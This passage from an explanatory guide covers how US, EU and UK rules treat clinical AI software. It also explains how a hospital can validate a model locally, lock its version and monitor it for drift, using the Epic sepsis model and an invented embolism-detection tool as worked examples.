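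In another new example, which could affect the invented hospital, the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a clinician finalises the draft and the software does not analyse the image itself. If the radiologist has missed a clot in a small outer branch, the drafting software will work from findings that omit it and may produce a fluent report that rules out an embolism. Both a regulated tool and an unregulated one would then have contributed to the misdiagnosis.

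For criterion 4, the FDA now accepts more general explanations and warns developers not to overload clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet".

The 2026 guidance also moves automation bias from the discussion of criterion 3 to that of criterion 4. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions have too little time to consider other information, so they are more likely to follow the software and cannot independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails criterion 4. It failed criterion 3 under the 2022 guidance, so it is a device under both versions. The FDA still has not said when a decision counts as urgent.

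Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only cited support is a 2004 aeronautics paper. The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed, but the FDA's conclusion can hold even if haste doesn't make doctors more trusting, because a doctor who has to respond to a sepsis alarm within minutes has no time to read a validation study.

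### What device status requires and an exemption removes

A developer's route to the US market depends on the device's risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval. DataGuidance describes a separate "de novo" request for low- to moderate-risk devices with no comparable product on the market. Most imaging software goes through premarket notification, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence may come from archived scans at other hospitals.

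Manufacturers still have duties after the sale. They must run a quality system, verify design changes, and report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. A significant change may need a new submission to the FDA unless the agency has already authorised a plan for it.

None of these device requirements applies to exempt software. The developer usually decides for itself that its product meets the four criteria. No regulator has to check the tool's accuracy before sale or approve its updates, and the device rules don't require the developer to report the tool's failures. The government can end the exemption for a software function that it finds reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after a notice and comment period. Privacy law and negligence law still apply.

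A hospital therefore has more to check when a tool is exempt. If the tool is a device, the hospital can ask for the FDA authorisation and check that the authorised use matches its own plans. If the tool is exempt, the hospital should ask the developer for the validation results and a written explanation of how the tool meets each criterion, and assume that nobody outside the company has checked either. A developer that cannot explain how the tool meets criterion 4 may be wrong to claim the exemption, and clinicians may be unable to review the basis for the tool's recommendations independently.

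Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their developers focus on administrative work and on following established guidelines, which do not trigger the device rules.

General-purpose chatbots are even further from FDA review, because their developers do not sell them for diagnosis. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues consulted ChatGPT-4o, and a hospital whose staff do the same cannot cite any device authorisation for that use.

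### Does independent review happen?

Criterion 4 depends on how the developer designs and explains the software, not on what clinicians do with it. The FDA says developers may in some cases need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Developers do not have to show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

The experiments give good reason to doubt that clinicians will review a tool's output just because they have the opportunity. Rahdari and colleagues saw clinicians skim an assistant's output, and in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not stop a biased model from misleading its users.

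Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. They ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also find it unusual that the FDA made changes this large without seeking public comment.

Critics of the 2022 guidance had the opposite complaint, that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. According to Covington, these critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. The statute refers to "recommendations", and the FDA relied heavily on the plural to require a list of options. It also excluded urgent decisions under criterion 3, which does not mention urgency.

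The first objection is the stronger one. A plural noun is a weak reason to make software show doctors alternatives that are not clinically appropriate. It is also unclear whether a list makes doctors more careful, judging by the radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues. The objection about urgency is weaker because the statute itself withholds the exemption from software that clinicians are meant to rely on primarily. An alarm that requires action within minutes comes close to that description, so the FDA has a stronger case now that it makes the argument under criterion 4.

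Both sets of critics could be right. The FDA may have read the exemption too narrowly in 2022, and the exemption may still rest on a mistaken belief about how clinicians behave. New guidance can correct the first problem, but the second comes from the statute.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is hard to classify under this scheme. The January guidance does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the four criteria. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, discusses the risks of such products and proposes ranking them on two axes.

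One axis is the activity that the software performs. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on it:

- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a clinician's supervision, such as preparing a prescription for a doctor to approve.
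- Fully autonomous action, such as prescribing without a clinician's involvement.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeats some of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

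If the invented hospital's guideline assistant used a language model, it would rank fairly low when it listed drugs for high blood pressure and higher if it told a doctor to stop a patient's blood thinner. The embolism tool only flags scans and generates no text, so the paper does not cover it.

The FDA is considering a higher risk ranking in the grid for measurements and similar outputs whose basis users often cannot verify. Difficulty of review would then raise a tool's risk by degrees, whereas under criterion 4 a tool either passes or fails. A graded approach seems closer to the experimental evidence, in which clinicians catch some errors and miss others.

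Before sale, a developer would run standard tests of the finished product's knowledge and safety, then confirm its performance in more realistic settings, possibly including a clinical trial. The FDA compares this to the way doctors qualify. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency has suggested this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to adopt it. If the FDA did, more of a tool's faults would first appear in hospitals. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but that this is "not always happening".

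The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices changes no rules. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA asks 26 questions in the paper and has requested comments by 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

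Covington also notes that the paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence the FDA would expect at each point on the grid, and how the grid relates to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. The FDA also asks for suggestions on how to handle updates to an underlying model that another company controls. Until the FDA answers these questions, a hospital considering a generative tool has to use the four criteria.

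Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative device yet. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, none of them generative. Innolitics says UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, has a supervised language-model function, but also describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. The two accounts may therefore differ only over what makes a device generative.

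### The European Union

In the EU, software with a medical purpose for individual patients is generally a device under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, the second lowest of four classes, unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, must assess devices in class IIa and above. Manufacturers can certify most class I software themselves.

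The hypothetical embolism tool and the sepsis alert could each fall into class IIb or III, depending on how directly their output drives the diagnosis. The guideline-matching assistant would probably be in class IIa if it makes recommendations for individual patients. An explanation that lets the doctor check its reasoning might exempt it in the United States, but not under these rules.

The EU's AI Act uses that classification. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk*, an AI product that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. All three tools would therefore probably be high-risk. Their developers would have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, in addition to the device rules.

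Those requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, moved the starting date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, outside product law, the requirements start on 2 December 2027. In the meantime, hospitals have one lighter duty, which is to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems.

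A product already lawfully on the EU market when the requirements begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, in which case all of them apply. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a hospital could buy a copy of an older tool after August 2028 that the new requirements do not cover. The exemption gives developers a reason to postpone improvements, and hospitals a reason to ask which version they are buying and when it first went on sale.

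The requirements could shrink before they take effect. Under the July amendment, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that developers need not do the same work twice. A larger change to the device rules, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, is also pending. It would exempt AI devices from most of the AI Act (Hogan Lovells, *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*) and change how the EU classifies medical software (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

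Parliament tried to add a similar exemption to the July amendment, but the final text left it out. The idea is still under discussion in the separate device reform. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded support from several member states for limiting the AI Act's application to devices, and reported that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. A hospital signing a long contract now should plan for the August 2028 date, though a later law may remove many of the requirements due to start then.

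### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. The EU's AI Act does not apply there. The 2002 regulations put much stand-alone software in the lowest class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product, so a British hospital should check who assessed the tool and not rely on the conformity mark alone. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation.

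## Validating a model on local patients and fixing the version

Authorisation means that somebody outside the company has examined a tool, but it rarely shows that patients do better when their doctors use it. It is also a weak guide to how the tool will perform on one hospital's patients, scanners and software, so the hospital has to test this itself (local validation) and then make sure it runs only the version it tested (locking).

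### Few devices have outcome trials

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for the evidence behind every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the 34 trials.

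The true number of outcome trials is probably higher. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summary of each device, so they could have missed trials that began after authorisation or that a hospital ran without the manufacturer. Their automated search for published outcome studies may also have missed some. But even if there were ten times as many trials, they would cover only about 2% of devices.

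The hypothetical embolism tool leads to 80 extra diagnoses a year, but there is no evidence on whether these make patients healthier. Some of the extra clots may be too small to justify the bleeding risk of treatment. A single hospital can rarely settle this, because deaths from other causes would obscure the effect of 80 diagnoses. It can test the tool's accuracy and ask the developer for outcome evidence from larger trials.

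In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who co-wrote the study, suggested asking vendors what the trial's registration number and main outcome were, whether its patients resembled the buyer's, and whom it excluded. For example, 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, whom emergency departments still treat.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

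Two studies examined whether devices with weak clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that reach the market by the same route. More than half the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

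Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap in the raw figures for 903 devices. Of the devices without a clinical study, 7.8% were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after they adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Devices whose documents did not show whether there was a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with one, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

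Hardware may explain part of the raw gap. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. A missing clinical study is therefore a reason to ask the developer harder questions, but a poor predictor of recall for a tool like the embolism software. A lack of recalls isn't very reassuring either, because somebody has to notice a fault before a recall can happen, and a tool that performs badly at one hospital may never be recalled.

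### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic record software, released a sepsis score in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

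In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers then tested the score on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts on 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the alerted stays, about 12%, involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the cases where an alert is most useful.

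Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and timed the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and ignored scores that arrived after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the clinically useful one. A hospital that uses the developer's definition may reproduce the developer's figures but learn very little about whether the model is clinically useful.

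Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four. The results still differed widely between sites:

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
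|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so they were in effect running different models under the same name.

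The figures also depend on what counts as a success. For the 60% in the table, the model succeeded if it raised an alert at any time before a patient developed sepsis. When each score was judged on whether it predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the same thresholds caught 25% to 44%, and staff would have had to assess between 24 and 69 alerts for each case. A nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now needs the four-hour figures.

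Wong and colleagues collected their data while the alerts were live, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to define sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. Testing both versions without showing clinicians the alerts would have avoided this possible bias, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

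The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several Epic models, including scores for deterioration and readmission, and found that they performed worse and less consistently than Epic had reported.

### Preparing the local test

ONC, the US government's health IT office, reports that 82% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. Only 57% checked all or most of their models for bias. The figures don't measure how thorough the checks were.

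The invented hospital first writes down the embolism tool's intended use. The tool flags possible clots on contrast CT scans of adults with a suspected embolism, and a radiologist reads every scan whether or not the tool flags it. This statement excludes scans ordered for other reasons, such as a cancer check, where clots are rarer and the flags less reliable.

Next, the hospital sets acceptance limits before anybody has seen a result, because people who have spent months installing a tool will find reasons to accept disappointing performance. The limits should cover sensitivity, specificity, the share of eligible scans the tool processes and how quickly each result arrives.

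Then the hospital runs the tool on past scans. A year's archive contains about 1,000 emboli, enough to check groups in which the tool might be weak. Suppose 200 of the emboli are in small outer branches, and the tool flags 140 of those and 760 of the other 800. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but radiologists need to know that it is 70% in the small branches and 95% elsewhere. The hospital should also compare results by age, sex, ethnicity, pregnancy and scanner, because the developer may not have done so. Only nine of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found reported any results by subgroup, and only three reported them by race or ethnicity.

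The hospital should also use the archive to choose the alert threshold, if the developer allows a choice. If a lower threshold raised the embolism tool's sensitivity from 90% to 94% but cut its specificity from 95% to 88%, the tool would flag 40 more clots a year and raise 630 more false alarms, about 16 for each extra clot. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a false alarm takes to dismiss and how many of those 40 clots the radiologists would have found anyway. The hospital should confirm its choice on new scans, because a threshold chosen for its results on one set of cases will usually do a little worse on the next.

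### How many scans the test needs

The number of scans depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points either way, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 140

Only scans that show an embolism count towards the 140. At the invented hospital, one scan in ten shows an embolism, so the hospital needs about 1,400 scans. At 10,000 scans a year, that takes about seven weeks. The hospital can use the other 1,260 scans to estimate specificity to within about 1.2 percentage points.

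Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of scans and take more than six months. A hospital where only 5% of scans show an embolus would need 2,800 scans even for the five-point margin. The number of emboli in any seven weeks varies by chance, so the test should stop at 140 emboli rather than on a fixed date.

The sample size limits how strict the acceptance criteria can be. Suppose the hospital requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 80%. The tool must then flag at least 121 of 140 emboli. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass more than nine times in ten, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass less than 5% of the time. If the hospital required the interval to lie above 85%, it would reject the 90% tool by chance roughly four times in ten.

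### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool processes live scans but clinicians do not see its output. The trial can expose faults that tests on archived scans miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers traced the fall to differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

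*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this phase to check the model's accuracy and to look for missing data, delays and patients the model was not built to handle. The invented hospital should also count the eligible scans that the embolism tool fails to analyse.

There is no standard method for running silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a review that found wide variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. Each hospital has to decide for itself what to do when the model's hidden output is right and the radiologist is wrong.

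In seven weeks, the invented tool would flag about 126 scans correctly and 63 wrongly. Radiologists working without it miss 120 of the 900 clots it flags in a year, so they would miss about 17 of these 126. Those patients would go home untreated even though the tool had flagged their clots. A sensible arrangement is to record the tool's output, wait until the radiologist signs the report, and then have a second radiologist review every flag that the report contradicts. The second radiologist would review about 80 scans, or 11 a week. The trial would no longer be completely silent, but the accuracy figures would be unaffected because the tool's output is recorded before the review.

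This review still won't find emboli that both the tool and the radiologist missed, about four in seven weeks. Without them, the tool appears to have flagged 126 of 136 emboli, or 93%, when the real figure is 90%. Rereading a sample of the scans in which neither found an embolus, as is done for the seeded-error test, would correct some of this overestimate.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team at an English hospital trust first ran an X-ray tool in shadow mode, then used the results to configure it and prepare the formal safety case. A silent run like this cannot show how clinicians respond to the output, so a hospital also needs the seeded-error test.

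One named person should then sign the decision to go live. ONC found that 74% of hospitals hold several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter hold four accountable. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but they can also produce the "accountability vacuum" that Agyei describes. The signed record should state the validation results, the model's known weaknesses, its exact version and who has the authority to switch it off.

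### What to freeze and record

The validation results apply only to the configuration the hospital tested, and the model is one part of that configuration. A guideline assistant built on a language model also has prompts and reference documents, which the embolism tool does not have.

| Component | What to record | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Version number and a digital fingerprint of the file | Produce a different answer for the same patient |
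| Threshold | Exact value | Add false alarms or missed cases |
| Preprocessing | Scanner settings, image format and the rules that select images | Feed the model a different picture |
| Prompts | Full text of the standing instructions | Change what the assistant recommends or leaves out |
| Reference documents | Edition and date of each guideline | Bring in new advice or leave old advice in place |
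| Interface | Screenshots, and when the output appears | Make clinicians follow the same output more or less often |

The interface is the easiest part to overlook because it does not affect the tool's accuracy, but it can affect the clinician's. The format of the suggestions made a large difference in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, though a developer might consider a switch from one suggested diagnosis to a list of five cosmetic.

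Published studies often don't report which version of a model they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial eye-imaging tools and found that only 27% reported the model version. A hospital reading one of the others cannot tell whether the results apply to the product on sale.

### Language models that a supplier runs

A hospital can store the embolism tool's files on its own servers and refuse updates. It has much less control over an assistant that sends each question to a language model on another company's computers. The assistant's developer may not control that model either. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that developers may know little about how the supplier trained, tested or updated the model. The supplier's choices can affect which questions the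 model refuses and how it formats its answers.

The usual remedy is version pinning, in which the assistant always calls a named, dated release of the model. Pinning depends on the supplier, which may eventually retire the release or change a safety filter around the model without changing the version name. A developer that needs a firmer lock can choose a model with downloadable weights and run it itself, but it then has to maintain the system and may have to accept a less capable model.

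Even a pinned model may give different answers to the same question. A language model writes its reply in small pieces, usually choosing each one partly at random from the likely options. Developers can reduce this randomness, but small differences in how the supplier's computers do the calculations may still change the answer. One correct reply is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer correctly again. If an assistant answers a particular question dangerously one time in 20, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time. The hospital would have to ask the question 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. The FDA's August discussion paper on generative devices includes this kind of testing, with repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations, according to Innolitics.

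A regression test can show whether a model has changed. The hospital or developer keeps a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, reruns it after every known update and at regular intervals, and investigates if the results worsen. It first has to run the set several times on an unchanged model to learn how much the score normally varies. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such tests for developers, proposed nightly reruns to the FDA in 2024 to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without warning. The method seems sound for large changes, but it would miss a small change that affects one rare drug interaction unless the test set included that interaction.

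Advance notice of a change is better than detecting it afterwards, so the supplier should tell the developer, and the developer the hospital, early enough for them to test the old and new versions side by side. Current rules do not guarantee this. Lenz points out that US quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again when its design changes, but a generative device may change continuously or lose accuracy without any distinct modification. If the supplier does not disclose a change, the manufacturer may not know that it needs to verify the device again.

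The FDA raises this problem in the August paper but does not settle it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked how manufacturers should detect and assess changes to another company's foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Covington adds that the mechanisms the FDA has in mind include contracts and technical controls. The agency would still expect the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, however much it knew about the model inside.

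The FDA also suggested a voluntary master file. The model's supplier would send the agency confidential information, and device manufacturers could refer to it in their own applications with the supplier's permission. Hall Render says the file could include the origin of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

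Such a file would help FDA reviewers more than hospitals, which would not see it. It would also depend on suppliers volunteering, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". None of this would cover a guideline assistant that is exempt from device regulation. A hospital using one could get a fixed model version and notice of updates only through its contract.

### What a lock guarantees

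Locking the model ensures that the hospital's test results apply to the software it is running. It also lets investigators reconstruct an error. If the hospital has kept the version that processed the scan of the 54-year-old woman in the invented example, it can rerun the scan to find out whether the model missed her clot or never received the images. A language model may give a different answer on a second run, so the hospital must also store the original question and reply.

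Locking a model does not make it accurate. The first Epic Sepsis Model had fixed coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, so it was already locked in the narrow sense when it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Locking also can't prevent drift, meaning changes in the patients and equipment. The kidney model failed its silent trial because the infants and images had changed, and a new CT scanner could cause the embolism tool to fail too.

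Locking a model can also keep a hospital on an inferior version. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

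## Monitoring a locked model and deciding when to change it

The age of Epic's first sepsis model does not show whether it still works at the hospitals that kept it. Locking a model does not prevent drift, which is a change in its performance when patients, equipment or staff practices change. A hospital has to monitor for drift as long as it uses the tool, and decide what to do when the results get worse.

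### How an unchanged model gets worse

New equipment is the simplest cause. An image-reading AI is trained on pictures from particular machines, and a new machine produces slightly different ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on about 116,000 past examinations from five UK screening services. The AI recommended further tests for 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine, compared with 6.3% on an older machine from the same manufacturer.

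The team then ran the AI silently at 12 screening sites in London, using a threshold they had set on scans about eight years old. In the first two weeks or so, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both periods, so the problem was the threshold. After the researchers adjusted it, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed for no more than two percentage points above the human reader, but the second service was still more than five points above.

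A change in the mix of patients or scans can have a similar effect. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports that CT scans of the heart's arteries at one hospital rose from 98 in four months of 2022 to 322 in the same months of 2023. The embolism software analysed only 37.6% of the 2023 scans, mainly because of a fault in how the hospital's system selected and sent the images. When doctors order more of a scan that a tool handles badly, the tool's overall performance falls even if nothing else changes.

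Risk scores that read patient records are vulnerable to changes in coding. If a laboratory renames a blood test, a sepsis score may stop receiving the result and treat it as missing. New rules for coding diagnoses can also make a score look better or worse without changing its predictions, because the hospital uses diagnosis codes to count the patients who had sepsis.

Successful treatment can make an accurate model look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Clinicians respond with fluids and drugs that prevent the fall, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would go into shock without treatment, and misses 20 others who go into shock. Its positive predictive value is 20% and its sensitivity is 50%. If early treatment prevents shock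 in ten of the flagged patients, the measured values will fall to 10% and 33%, although the model predicts shock as well as before.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low and its apparent positive predictive value about 65% too low. A hospital could get unbiased figures by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but that becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. Their method recovered the true figures in simulation, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, separated from the effects of other differences between treated and untreated patients.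 Negative predictive value needs no correction if the model influences care only through its alerts, so a hospital can track how many patients without an alert go on to develop sepsis.

Steady accuracy doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withhold treatment as a result, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way without any loss of measured performance.

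The embolism tool largely avoids both problems because it looks for a clot that is already there, and later treatment does not remove the clot from the scan.

It is unclear how common drift is in clinical AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations. These came from several fields, so the figure does not mean that 91% of medical tools will get worse.

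### How long a fall takes to notice

Suppose the invented hospital introduces a new scanning protocol that changes the timing of the contrast dye, and the embolism tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The timing may well affect sensitivity. In the incidental embolism study, the software found seven of nine clots on scans taken in the late arterial phase and nine of 16 on scans taken in the later venous phase, though these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

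The tool now flags 800 of the year's 1,000 emboli and misses 200. If clinicians still find about 98% of the emboli it flags and 50% of those it misses, they find 882 instead of 930, which is 48 fewer a year, or about four a month.

A control chart is a common way to detect such a fall. Each month, the hospital calculates the share of emboli that the tool flagged and compares it with a lower limit. A three-sigma chart sets that limit three standard deviations below the expected result, so that chance alone rarely triggers a signal. With 83 emboli a month and an expected sensitivity of 90%, the limit is:

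0.9 − 3 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.80

The tool's new sensitivity is almost exactly on the limit, so the chart has about an even chance of signalling each month. If the hospital checks only a random tenth of its scans, the sample will contain about eight emboli a month, and the limit must be much lower to allow for chance variation.

| Invented hospital | Every scan checked | One scan in ten checked |
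|---|---|---|
| Emboli checked each month | 83 | 8 |
| Chart signals if the tool flags | 66 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Monthly chance of a signal | 51% | 5.6% |
| Average time to a signal | About 2 months | About 18 months |
| Extra emboli missed by then | About 8 | About 70 |

The average time is one divided by the monthly chance. These figures assume that sensitivity falls to 80% all at once and stays there, that emboli are spread evenly over the year, and that the tool's results on different scans are independent. They also assume that the final diagnosis identifies every embolism and is available at the end of the month. In practice, some diagnoses will arrive late or never, so the real delays would be longer.

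Checks that take less work can be much weaker. Counting flags requires no diagnoses, and this kind of check exposed the misplaced threshold in London. But if the embolism tool's false flags stayed at 450 a year, its total flags would fall only from 1,350 to 1,250. A three-sigma chart of monthly flags would take more than six years on average to signal. Using the radiologists' reports as the final diagnosis would overstate the tool's sensitivity, as in the silent trial, and hide part of its fall. Sensitivity would appear to fall from about 95% to 89%.

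Rereading a random sample of unflagged scans helps with that problem. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this kind of audit for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. A cumulative chart, which adds up small shortfalls from month to month, would usually detect a lasting fall sooner than one that judges each month separately.

The hospital shouldn't have to wait for a chart, because it chose to change the protocol. It can repeat its seven-week validation test on scans made with the new protocol. A tool with 80% sensitivity would almost certainly fail that test. Better still, the hospital can try the protocol on one scanner first. Charts are most useful for unannounced changes, such as a software update on the scanner.

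Many hospitals have no such system. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes radiology AI monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

### Keep, restrict, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

A signal should start an investigation. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the precise cause before altering the model. If the new dye timing is to blame, the hospital may be able to go back to the old timing for patients with a suspected embolism and leave the tool alone. Otherwise it has five options:

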